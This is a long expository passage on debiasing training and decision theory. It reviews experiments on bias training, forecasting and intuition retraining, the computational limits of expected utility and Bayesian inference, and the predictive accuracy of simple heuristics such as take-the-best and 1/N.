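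### A business case nobody announced

In all these experiments people knew that they were taking a test of judgment. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, looked for an effect of training when people did not know they were being tested. Graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, signed up to play the game about confirmation bias. In one of their regular courses they also had to solve a case about a motor-racing team, with nothing to connect it to the game. Some students had played the game before they solved the case, and others had not.

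The head of the team must decide whether to race, given attractive prize money and a history of engine failures. One graph shows the temperature at each race in which the engine failed, and on its own it shows no clear pattern. Another shows the temperature at the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail on a day this cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

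Of the 108 untrained students, 72 per cent made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 59 per cent of the 182 trained students. Sellier and colleagues described this as a 29 per cent reduction, but their data give 19 per cent, the figure in the journal's current abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. The absolute difference is 13 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 2 to 24.

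The students had picked their own sessions, so those who played early may have been better decision makers to begin with. They scored slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the game could have caused that. To reduce the problem, Sellier and colleagues looked at the 94 students who had signed up to play within three days of the case, before or after. Among them, 48 per cent of the trained students and 73 per cent of the untrained ones chose to race. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but the groups are small and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. The evidence on retention is even weaker. Of the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63 per cent chose to race, but the group is too small to show whether that rate is really lower than the 72 per cent among untrained students.

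It is also unclear what the students had learned. The trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than the untrained ones (1.5 on average, compared with 2.1) and about as many against. Sellier and colleagues infer that the trained students had stopped looking mainly for support for racing, but grant that people may write such arguments to justify a decision they have already made. The trained students also paid no more attention to temperature, the key to the case. Withdrawing was the cautious choice, so a game that only made people warier would have had the same effect. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for students' confidence in their decisions. The effect remained, but confidence is a poor measure of caution. A similar case in which the data favoured racing would be a better test.

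Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) raise a different objection in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*. They suspect that the students had learned a trick, looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and would still favour their own beliefs in other ways. They may well be right, but a trick that people remember to use unprompted on an unfamiliar problem is still useful.

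### Forecasting real events

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) had two advantages over the racing study: it randomly assigned volunteers to either less than an hour of training or none, and it checked their forecasts against what happened. The volunteers took part in four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, each lasting eight months or more. Each year they could choose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

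The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score:

$$B=\sum_i (f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *f* is the probability a forecaster gave to each possible outcome, and *o* is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the rest. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Answering 50 per cent to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

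The trained forecasters' scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of the untrained group. If an untrained forecaster scored 0.30, a trained one would score about 0.27 or 0.28. The gain is modest, but it appeared in every tournament, and the training took less than an hour. The forecasters knew they were in a contest, and most were keen and highly educated. Chang and colleagues also counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and if training affected who kept going, the two groups would no longer be strictly comparable.

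A larger difficulty is that warnings about biases were only one part of the training. The volunteers also learned to start from how often similar events had happened, to revise their forecasts as evidence arrived and to average independent estimates. Later versions added advice on political analysis. Chang and colleagues cannot say which parts helped. They read earlier research as showing that lessons which only inform people about biases are the cheapest kind and the least effective, so the statistical advice may account for most of the benefit.

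### First answers and second thoughts

Kenyon and Beaulac are pessimistic because they assume that people feel drawn to a wrong answer and must catch themselves in time. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) tested whether training could instead change the first answer that comes to mind. (System 1 is psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking.) In one of their problems, a person drawn at random from a group of 996 businessmen and 4 firemen is brave. Many people guess that he is a fireman. That is the better guess only if bravery is more than 249 times as common among firemen as among businessmen.

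People had three seconds to give a first answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left them little attention for reasoning. They then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked. Between two sets of these problems, the trained group worked through three more and read a short explanation after each. The training took less than five minutes. A randomly chosen control group did the same three problems without the explanations.

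With training, the share of correct first answers rose from 27 to 75 per cent, compared with a rise from 40 to 46 per cent in the control group. A second study tested the conjunction fallacy, in which people think a robotics graduate is more likely to be "a cashier and a computer hacker" than a cashier, though every cashier who hacks is also a cashier. Correct first answers rose from 16 to 60 per cent with training and hardly changed without it. So most of the people who improved no longer had to correct themselves, which is useful for anyone who must decide quickly.

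Boissin and colleagues invited the trained groups back after two months. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the 34 and 41 people who returned.

| Problem and answer | Before training | Just after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, first answer | 28% | 77% | 59% |
| Base rates, final answer | 53% | 87% | 81% |
| Conjunctions, first answer | 14% | 63% | 43% |
| Conjunctions, final answer | 5% | 63% | 34% |

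Much of the gain remained, although the conjunction group lost about half of its improvement in final answers. People trained on base rates did no better on conjunctions, and vice versa, but Boissin and colleagues note that they did not try to encourage transfer, for example by having people compare different problems. They argue that nobody can learn probability from scratch in five minutes, so the explanations must have brought out something people already half understood. Nisbett reached a similar conclusion about the law of large numbers.

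### How long it lasts and how far it carries

For *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) taught Hungarian students about ten biases in three-hour sessions, using two methods. For some biases, the students had an ordinary lesson with examples, an explanation and advice. For the rest, they also compared stories that looked different but contained the same error, worked out what the stories had in common, and planned how to handle such situations in their own lives. Two groups of 50 students had the training, with the methods swapped between them so that each bias was taught both ways. Another 54 students had no training.

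Four weeks later, Aczel and colleagues found no significant improvement on anchoring, framing, sunk costs, overconfidence or outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) with either method. The only gain was on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as ignoring sample size. Only the students who had compared stories did significantly better than the untrained group on this score, and they did not do significantly better than the students who had the ordinary lesson. The test had one question for each bias, so it could easily have missed moderate effects. The results are still disappointing for three hours of training, especially on sunk costs, where a semester of practice had such a large effect.

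In their 2021 review, Korteling and colleagues looked for every study that tested debiasing at least two weeks after training, or in a realistic situation unlike the training. Of the 52 papers they found, 12 qualified, and these described 17 experiments. All 12 papers measured retention, but only the one by Sellier and colleagues met the standard for transfer. Eleven of the 12 tested games or videos, mostly against the same six biases the intelligence agency had chosen. The longest interval between training and testing was 12 weeks, compared with 16 months for the semester-long course.

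Most of these experiments found that games reduced biases and that much of the effect lasted. Games usually did better than videos, and playing twice often helped. But in one experiment a game did no better than a lecture with slides, and in another none of three games was ahead of a video after 12 weeks. One team included people who had watched an unrelated video, and found them less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it. The games had larger effects than that, but in trials without an untrained group, some of the apparent retention is probably due to practice.

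Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life. They think biases come from the way the brain works and evolved, so they expect training to have shallow effects. They somewhat understate the evidence for transfer. They searched for papers that used the words "debiasing" or "bias mitigation", and the 12 they found do not include the disguised telephone surveys about baseball and sunk costs. They also take the 19 per cent from the racing case to be the share of students who showed transfer, when it is the relative drop in wrong choices. But these corrections add only a few studies, none of which followed people for as long as a year.

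Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, combined 54 randomized trials with 10,941 students. The trials tested classroom teaching, group discussions, games and videos. The average benefit was small but statistically significant, according to *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?*, a news summary from Briefly. The game experiments found much larger effects, of 1 or more. Part of the difference probably arises because Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores, on problems much like those in the game, while a randomized trial with an untrained group subtracts the effect of practice.

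### Useful heuristics and blanket doubt

Heuristics often give good answers, so training that made people distrust them could do harm. Kenyon and Beaulac avoid part of this problem by defining "bias" as any disposition to reach a certain kind of conclusion, and proposing to correct it only where it causes trouble. Experiments would have to test whether trained people can tell where a bias causes trouble and where it doesn't.

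Boissin and colleagues have the most direct evidence. Some of their problems reversed the numbers, so that the brave person came from a group of 996 firemen and 4 businessmen, and the stereotype and the base rate both pointed to a fireman. Someone who had learned to reject whatever came to mind first would get these problems wrong, but the trained group's first answers were still about 96 per cent accurate. The group had learned when to override the stereotype, at least for this kind of problem.

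The game experiments are much less reassuring, because high scores on their tests do not rule out overcorrection. In one question, Yoon and colleagues asked whether it is good that US Supreme Court judges serve for life, and then what percentage of Americans would agree with one's answer. In polls, 60 per cent of Americans thought it was not good. A person who shares that view and guesses that 92 per cent agree gets a score of 0.2 out of 1, while guesses of 60 per cent and 5 per cent both get full marks. One's own opinion is some evidence of what other people think, but a player who had learned to ignore it altogether would look perfectly unbiased. The anchoring questions have the same flaw, since an estimate that overshoots the truth away from the anchor also gets full marks.

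The Brier score penalizes excessive doubt. A forecaster whom the training taught to doubt everything would give probabilities near 50 per cent on every question and score near 0.5, even on questions with an obvious answer. Chang and colleagues' trained forecasters became more accurate, so any doubt they learned did not outweigh the benefits of the training.

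## How much calculation the normative rules demand

The training described so far involved little arithmetic, since people can ignore a sunk cost or distrust a sample of two without calculating anything. Critics of normative training are concerned with harder problems, such as choosing a mortgage, where applying expected utility theory literally might mean weighing hundreds of possible outcomes. Becker and colleagues argue that logic, probability theory and expected utility place "unrealistically high cognitive demands" on people who apply them to realistic problems. They call this the key limitation of teaching such principles.

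For this point they cite the psychologist Richard Larrick's (2004) handbook chapter *Debiasing*, which covers incentives, training in statistical and economic rules, and tools such as decision analysis and computer support. An AI-generated abstract of the chapter lists people's resistance and the difficulty of adopting new strategies as the main obstacles, and does not mention the amount of calculation. Soll and colleagues cite the same chapter for the benefits of education, rules of thumb and decision aids. Larrick also helped run the successful experiment on teaching cost-benefit rules. He may well think that some normative methods demand too much, but his work is poor support for a general case against teaching principles.

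The objection therefore needs its own argument, and it combines three claims. People may lack the time and memory for the calculation, they may not know the probabilities or even the options that go into it, or the problem may be too hard for any computer. These claims should be kept separate because they call for different remedies. For example, a spreadsheet can do the multiplication for someone who is short of time, but it cannot supply a missing probability.

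### Time and memory

Suppose Sam is choosing among ten flats, and five uncertain events matter: whether Sam keeps their job, whether the employer allows work from home, whether a partner moves in, whether a planned train line opens and whether heating prices rise. Five yes-or-no events can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so Sam has 10 × 32 = 320 outcomes to value. At a minute each, this would take more than five hours, and Sam would still have to estimate how likely each combination of events is. A sixth event would double the number of outcomes to 640, and ten events would produce 10,240.

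Probabilities multiply in the same way. A doctor who considers one disease and 19 symptoms, each either present or absent, is dealing with 20 variables. A full joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of them. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and the doctor needs

$$2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$$

of them. With 30 variables, the number passes a billion.

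The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people cannot revise their beliefs by updating probabilities, because the number of calculations grows exponentially. According to the formula he relied on, someone with *n* beliefs would need 2ⁿ additions to work out the new probability of one of them. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, replies that this is the worst case, in which every belief bears directly on every other. Most beliefs do not bear directly on each other. For example, Millgram's beliefs about his corner grocery affect his views on East Asian politics only because he buys his newspaper there and trusts that it is a genuine copy of *The New York Times*. If he is sure the copy is genuine, he can ignore the grocery when he revises those views.

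Similar shortcuts would help Sam and the doctor. If each event changes the value of a flat by a fixed amount, whatever else happens, the expected utility of flat *a* is

$$EU(a)=b_a+\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_i\,e_{a,i}$$

Here *b* is the value of the flat if none of the events happens, *p* is the probability of an event, and *e* is how much that event changes the flat's value. Sam now needs six values for each flat, or 60 in all, and five probabilities. The doctor can cut even more numbers if the symptoms are independent of one another, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. The doctor then needs only 39 probabilities: one for how common the disease is and two for each of the 19 symptoms.

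An assumption that simplifies the calculation may be false. Suppose that fever and chills are each four times as common in patients with sepsis as in other patients. A doctor who treats the two symptoms as independent will use a likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. With the clinic's prior odds of 1 to 9, this gives odds of 16 to 9, or a 64 per cent chance of sepsis. But if chills always come with the fever, they add no information, so the ratio is only 4 and the chance of sepsis is 31 per cent. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) raises the same issue for Bayesian models of human thought: researchers must ask whether the restrictions that make a calculation feasible are reasonable for the problem.

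### Small worlds and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, who founded modern Bayesian decision theory in the 1950s, intended it only for what he called small worlds, where a person can consider in advance everything that might happen. He compared this approach to the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite approach to "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." His son recounts in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) that Savage thought it "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess this way. Binmore (2017) notes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world.

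Savage's two examples are difficult for different reasons. A chess player knows every rule and legal move, and lacks only the power to follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game. Binmore even says that games are small worlds almost by definition. Someone planning a picnic has much less to calculate but cannot list everything that might spoil the day, so a faster computer would help only with the chess.

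Binmore explains why Savage's theory needs a small world. Savage imagined a person who starts with gut feelings, asks what she would believe after each possible course of events, and adjusts these beliefs until they are consistent. She has prior probabilities only once she has done this. Bayes' theorem then just saves her from having to remember all the conclusions she has already reached. In a large world she can never finish the exercise, because something may happen that she never considered and so gave no prior probability. Binmore's example is the credit crunch of 2007–2008.

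Guessing the missing probabilities is risky too. One old suggestion is to treat possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. If Sam knows nothing about a new programme and lists only "success" and "failure", the chance of success is a half. If Sam splits failure into high costs and low demand, the chance of success drops to a third, although Sam has learned nothing. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Binmore points out that a roulette player who feels lucky may bet in a perfectly consistent way on the wrong probabilities.

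Herzog and Hertwig conclude that Bayesian updating and rational choice theory can be the right standard in small worlds but not in large ones. This problem is more serious than a shortage of time, because neither practice nor software removes it. Normative training may still be useful in a large world. Binmore himself accepts prior probabilities that have worked well in similar situations, and he thinks Bayesian decision theory is arguably as good a modelling tool as any other. In the forecasting tournaments, training that included statistical rules made the volunteers more accurate, even though nobody could have listed everything that might affect the events. However, each question came with a fixed list of possible answers, which most people in a large world do not have.

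A heuristic takes less information to apply than a normative rule, but a person who switches to one still needs some reason to think that it suits her situation.

### Problems that are hard for computers

Becker and colleagues also say that computing the best decision for every possible situation is too demanding "for both people and computers". Much of the evidence for claims like this concerns Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows to each variable from those that directly affect it. In a network of 20 yes-or-no variables with at most three incoming arrows each, a computer needs no more than 20 × 2³ = 160 probabilities instead of about a million, but combining them can still take a very long time.

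Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also quickly solve a large family of other problems, including many logic puzzles. Nobody has found a fast general method for these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the result holds because a logic puzzle can be built into a network.

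For example, suppose a host is choosing which of 50 people to invite, under rules such as "invite Anna or Ben, or leave out Carl". Let a coin toss decide whether each person is on the list, and let a final variable in the network be true only if the list obeys all the rules. Then

$$P(\text{all rules obeyed})=\frac{\text{number of acceptable lists}}{2^{50}}$$

This probability is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution. So a computer that could always work out such probabilities quickly could also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, without checking all 2⁵⁰ (more than a thousand trillion) lists.

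The theorem is about the worst case, and few real problems look like this puzzle. Suermondt and Cooper (1991), in *A Combination of Exact Algorithms for Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks*, state that it allows the network to have any structure and any of its variables to have known values. Inference is much easier in a network with at most one path between any two variables. If each variable also has a limited number of values and arrows, the time needed to update the network grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

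Inference in a Bayesian network is fast if the network has a small treewidth, which roughly measures how far it departs from a simple tree. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) proved that no method can be fast for all networks with large treewidth, unless a widely used assumption in complexity theory is false. Engineers who build these networks try to keep the treewidth small by giving each variable only a few incoming arrows.

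Approximation helps in some cases. Huggins reports that finding an approximate answer with guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard in the worst case, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby later found a fast randomized method for networks without extreme probabilities. The invitation puzzle has extreme probabilities, because changing one name can move the final variable from certainly true to certainly false. Medical symptoms are usually less clear-cut. A disease might raise the chance of a headache from 10 to 40 per cent, for example. It is hard to encode a logic puzzle with a symptom like that, and the computer's task is easier as a result.

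Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that choosing well can be hard even with a handful of actions and only two possible signals. In one example, an investor understands how a company's condition, its accounts and its auditors produce the published report, but has no table showing how likely each report is in each condition. Under a standard assumption, no fast method can always find the best action from such knowledge, unless one action is best whatever the truth is. The hard part is working out the table. The sepsis clinic already had the corresponding figures in last year's records, and the rest took a few lines of arithmetic.

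Liu also shows when sampling can replace an exact calculation. A computer simulates many cases, keeps those that produce the observed signal, and picks the action that does best among them. If it simulated 1,000 patients at the clinic, about 170 would have the symptoms and about 80 of those would have sepsis. The estimated chance of sepsis would typically be off by about 4 percentage points, which is accurate enough for many purposes. But a signal that occurs once in a million cases would probably not appear in the simulation at all. Liu therefore needs a limit on the number of possible signals, and even then the method guarantees good results only on average, with high probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions several more refined methods, including Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples step by step.

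Sam's choice of flat is still tractable despite these theorems, because a spreadsheet can handle 320 outcomes in an instant once Sam has filled in the numbers.

### Standards and procedures

A normative model can also help people who never do its calculations. The forecasting researchers used the Brier score to judge their volunteers, but no volunteer had to calculate one to forecast well. Similarly, a researcher with good data can use expected utility to find out which of two simple rules leads to better choices, and then teach the better rule without any mathematics. Becker and colleagues reject expected utility as a procedure for people to follow, but they still use it to rate strategies, subtracting a penalty for the time and thought each one takes.

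Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman (2009), in *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?*, hold that good decision makers should not make systematic mathematical errors, except when avoiding them would take excessive computing power.

Millgram thinks such exemptions need limits. Suppose John has a mental block about mathematics and fails his final exam. A detailed enough model of his mind would show that he could not have passed. If an easier method became rational whenever a harder one was beyond someone's ability, John's way of reaching the wrong answers would be rational, and so would anything else anyone does. There would then be no point in taking a course to become more rational.

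Whether a rule is too hard depends on who is using it and for what purpose. Millgram describes a high school student who fails to solve a college-level problem that he received by mistake. The teacher excuses him. Three months later, as a college student with the same talents, he fails to solve the same problem, and the teacher tells him that he could have done it if he had started earlier or found a tutor. Similarly, critics of normative training cannot simply take people's present abilities as the limit, because training is meant to improve those abilities.

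Still, the distinction between standards and procedures does more to justify normative models than to justify teaching them. A student who learns that the best choice maximizes expected utility, but cannot estimate it, knows how a well-informed judge would evaluate her decision but doesn't yet know what to choose. If computers can't solve the problem either, even the judge will have to approximate.

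### Rules that need no probabilities

Some normative rules can guide a choice without any of this calculation. Suppose Sam has no idea what programme A will return, but knows that B will return 100 dollars more in every case. Then for any probabilities, and any utility function that rises with wealth,

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(w+r_i+100)>\sum_i p_i\,u(w+r_i)$$

Every utility on the left is higher than the matching one on the right, so Sam can choose B without knowing any probabilities. Liu's theorem exempts this case because B is best whatever happens. If B were better in some cases and worse in others, ignoring the 200 dollars would still prevent one mistake, but Sam would also have to estimate the future returns to make the choice.

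How much force the objection has therefore depends on what a course teaches:

| What people learn | Work involved | Information needed | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore sunk costs | Compare future returns | Which option has the larger return | Slight |
| Do not infer a cause without a comparison | Almost none | Whether there was a fair comparison | Slight |
| Bayes' theorem for one symptom, in natural frequencies | One addition and one division | Three frequencies | Serious only if the frequencies are unknown |
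| Expected utility for ten options and five events | 320 multiplications | 320 values and up to 31 probabilities | Serious by hand; software leaves the problem of inputs |
| Bayes' theorem for 19 related symptoms | Far too much to do by hand | Up to 1,048,575 probabilities | Serious, sometimes even with a computer |

The rules in the first two rows come from normative models, yet they are as simple as many heuristics. According to Chicago Booth's *Not Beyond Repair*, an article about how organizations correct their members' errors, people remember slogans and short procedures more easily than formal financial or statistical analysis, and pass them on with less distortion. The article also notes that some of these corrections come from economics or statistics. A company that wants a simple rule can therefore take one from a normative model, as Bishop and colleagues did for their course.

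The difficulty of calculation also does little to explain why training in such rules so often has limited effects. The Hungarian students failed to improve on sunk costs, which required no difficult calculation. In the law of large numbers experiments, some people never thought of applying a rule, so a simpler one would not have helped them.

For problems like the one in the last row of the table, a shortage of data may be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of computing power. Nineteen yes-or-no symptoms can occur in 524,288 combinations. A clinic with 10,000 patients a year will see at most 2 per cent of these combinations each year, many of them only once. Even with unlimited computing power, a doctor would have to estimate most of the probabilities from very few cases or none.

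## How a rule that ignores information can predict well

A doctor who tries to estimate a probability for every combination of symptoms soon has too few patients to learn from. Simple heuristics need far fewer estimates. Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a heuristic can therefore be more accurate, as well as quicker, than a method that uses all the available information.

### Three simple rules

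The best known of these heuristics is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). People can use it to guess which of two things ranks higher on something they don't know, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It has three steps:

1. Look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
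3. Choose the option that this cue favours, and ignore the remaining cues.

If the options do not differ on any cue, the person guesses. The validity of a cue is

$$v=\frac{R}{R+W}$$

where *R* is the number of past comparisons in which the cue pointed to the right option, and *W* is the number in which it pointed to the wrong one. Pairs that do not differ on the cue count towards neither. A cue can therefore be very valid and seldom useful. Among German cities, being the capital is a perfect sign of a larger population, but it only helps in comparisons that include Berlin.

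In tallying, a person counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with more. Every cue has the same weight, however much the options differ on it.

The 1/N rule splits money equally among the available options. An investor with 10,000 dollars and five funds puts 2,000 dollars into each, without looking at how the funds have done.

Researchers usually compare take-the-best and tallying with a weighted sum, in which every cue counts but better cues count for more. Linear regression, the standard way to estimate the weights, finds the ones that best fit past cases and accounts for overlap between cues.

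Suppose Sam is choosing between two flats, on Elm Street and Oak Street, and wants to guess which will cost more to heat. In the table, 1 means that the flat has the feature, and each feature suggests a higher bill. The weight is the natural logarithm of *v*/(1 − *v*), which is correct if the features are independent of one another once we know which flat costs more.

| Cue | Validity | Weight | Elm Street | Oak Street |
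|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large floor area | 90% | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Single glazing | 80% | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Top floor | 70% | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Faces north | 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

With take-the-best, Sam starts with floor area, finds no difference and moves on to glazing. Only the Elm Street flat has single glazing, so Sam picks Elm Street without asking about the other two features. With tallying, Sam picks Oak Street, which has the higher count by three to two. The weighted sum is 2.2 + 1.4 = 3.6 for Elm Street and 2.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 3.4 for Oak Street, so it narrowly favors Elm Street, as take-the-best does.

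Now suppose that Sam worked out the validity of glazing from 20 pairs of flats, of which 16 fitted the rule. If one of those 16 had gone the other way, the validity would have been 75 per cent and the weight 1.1. That one pair would have changed the answer of the weighted sum, which uses the most information, from Elm Street to Oak Street, by 3.4 to 3.3. Take-the-best would still have favoured Elm Street, because glazing would still have come second in the order, and tallying would still have favoured Oak Street, because it does not use the validities.

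### Bias, variance and noise

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the success of simple rules with a standard result from statistics:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Bias here means statistical bias, the difference between the truth and the average of a method's predictions across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance measures how much those predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is variation in the outcome itself, which no method can predict.

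Suppose that monthly heating bills in Sam's building average 110 dollars, with a standard deviation of 30 dollars. Sam does not know these figures and wants to predict the bill for one more flat. One option is to always guess 100 dollars, the city average. That guess is 10 dollars too low, so its squared bias is 100. It never changes, so its variance is zero. The noise is 30² = 900, which brings the total to 1,000.

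Sam could instead ask *n* neighbours and guess the average of their bills. This method has no bias, but its variance is 900/*n*, because another set of neighbours would give a different average.

| Neighbours asked | Error of the fixed guess | Error of the neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 + 0 + 900 = 1,000 | 0 + 225 + 900 = 1,125 |
| 9 | 100 + 0 + 900 = 1,000 | 0 + 100 + 900 = 1,000 |
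| 25 | 100 + 0 + 900 = 1,000 | 0 + 36 + 900 = 936 |

Sam does better to ignore the neighbours and keep the fixed guess when there are only four of them, even if asking takes no effort, but should use their answers when there are 25. The fixed guess does well on small samples only because it happens to be close to the building's average bill. If that average were 150 dollars, the guess's squared bias would be 2,500, and asking a single neighbour would be better.

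A method with high variance is prone to overfitting, meaning it fits the accidents of a sample along with the real pattern. Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with a year of daily temperatures in London. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 days. More complex curves matched the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple one (a polynomial of degree 4) predicted the other days better than simpler or more complex curves did. They then invented a place whose true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. With 30 noisy observations, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve can match the true pattern exactly.

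Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that take-the-best predicts well because its variance is low. Most of the flexible methods they consider can reproduce any pattern of choices that take-the-best can, so its bias cannot be lower than theirs. Its variance is low largely because it ignores the overlap between cues. A more thorough version would estimate the validity of each cue only from pairs that the earlier cues had left undecided. If each cue separates half of the remaining pairs, a sample of 200 pairs leaves 100 for the second cue, 50 for the third and 25 for the fourth, so the order of the later cues would rest on very little evidence. Take-the-best avoids this by using all 200 pairs to judge every cue.

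### Tests on new cases

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein carried out the best-known test in 1999. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes its design. The test used 20 sets of real data, each with 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues, on topics including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. For each set, a computer learned from a random half of the objects and then compared pairs from the other half.

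One problem was to say which of two American cities had more homelessness. The most valid of the six cues was rent control: when only one city had it, that city had the higher rate in 90 per cent of pairs. A cue does not have to be a cause, so this is not evidence that rent control makes people homeless. Gigerenzer and colleagues print the data for Los Angeles, Chicago, New York and New Orleans, which make six pairs. Take-the-best and tallying each get five pairs right, and both get Chicago and New York wrong. New York has rent control and Chicago does not, but Chicago had 6,618 homeless people per million and New York had 5,024.

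The table shows the averages for all 20 problems. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Linear regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| First differing cue, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known cases best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new ones, compared with four for take-the-best. The result surprised specialists. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences of decision theorists to guess how the two would compare, the experienced ones usually expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

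Looking at the cues in random order lowered accuracy by six points, twice the gap between take-the-best and regression. The computer could work out a good order from its half of the data, and it applied that order without mistakes. People who are taught take-the-best also need some way to get a good order.

Finding the best order of cues does not help, however. In a test that used nine cues to compare the populations of 83 German cities, a computer searched all 362,880 orders for the one that made the fewest mistakes on half of the cities. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, that order did worse on the other half than ranking the cues by validity.

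Take-the-best has also done well against more sophisticated methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a test in which Nick Chater and colleagues used the same German cities to compare it with a neural network, two methods that match new cases to remembered ones, and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best did at least as well as all of them when the training sample was up to 40 per cent of the cities, but worse with larger samples. However, Chater's team tested the methods on all the cities, including those in the training sample, which favours methods that memorize. When Brighton tested them only on new cities, take-the-best was the most accurate at every sample size. He found similar results in most of the 20 data sets from the 1999 test.

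Bayesian networks built by Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey did better than take-the-best on those 20 problems, but estimating which cues depended on which took days of computing. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that take-the-best came within three percentage points of the networks on average. A simpler Bayesian method that treats all the cues as independent scored between the two. Take-the-best was ahead of regression by about three points as well, so this test doesn't support the idea that using less information is always more accurate. It does suggest that a person with no computer loses little accuracy by using one good cue.

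The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how to get the best balance of risk and return from a set of investments, yet he divided his own retirement savings equally. His method requires the average return of each fund, how much that return varies, and how the returns of each pair of funds move together. For 25 funds, that means 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances, or 350 numbers in total, but ten years of monthly data contain only 120 observations per fund.

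Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 1/N with 14 such methods on seven investment problems. For each month, they used the previous ten years of data to choose each method's portfolio. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that 1/N came first of the 15 on certainty-equivalent return, the safe return an investor would value as much as the risky portfolio. It came second on turnover, the amount of trading required, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, the extra return per unit of risk. None of the 14 methods consistently earned better returns. These rankings do not show how large the differences were. The rule also doesn't help investors choose which funds to divide their money among.

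Experienced managers often assume that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months will not buy again. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a study in which this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model that used more of each customer's history.

### Conditions that favour each rule

None of these rules works everywhere. The table summarizes the conditions that researchers have found to favour each one.

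| Rule | Does well when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Cue weights fall steeply, cues overlap, or there are few cues for the number of options | Later cues cannot overturn the first one, or mostly repeat it |
| Tallying | Cues are about equally valid, there are many of them, and past cases are few | There is little to gain from estimating weights, and errors in different cues cancel out |
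| 1/N | Returns are hard to predict, records are short and there are many options | The alternatives require too many estimates |

With yes-or-no cues, take-the-best always gives the same answer as the weighted sum if it takes the cues in order of weight and each weight is larger than all the later ones put together. For example, if four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, once an option is ahead on one cue, the rest cannot reverse the result. Sam's weights do not fall steeply enough, because floor area has a weight of 2.2 and the other three cues add up to 2.6. If one flat were large and the other had the remaining three features, the two methods would disagree.

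This result assumes that the weights and the order are known. When a computer has to learn the order from a sample, steep weights don't guarantee that take-the-best will do well. In an environment with steep weights and unrelated cues, Gigerenzer and Brighton found in simulations that take-the-best did worse than the thorough version that re-ranks the cues at each step. It did better in an environment where the cues worked like exam questions of increasing difficulty, so that anyone who could answer a hard one could also answer the easier ones. Both versions had negligible bias in both environments, and the differences came almost entirely from variance.

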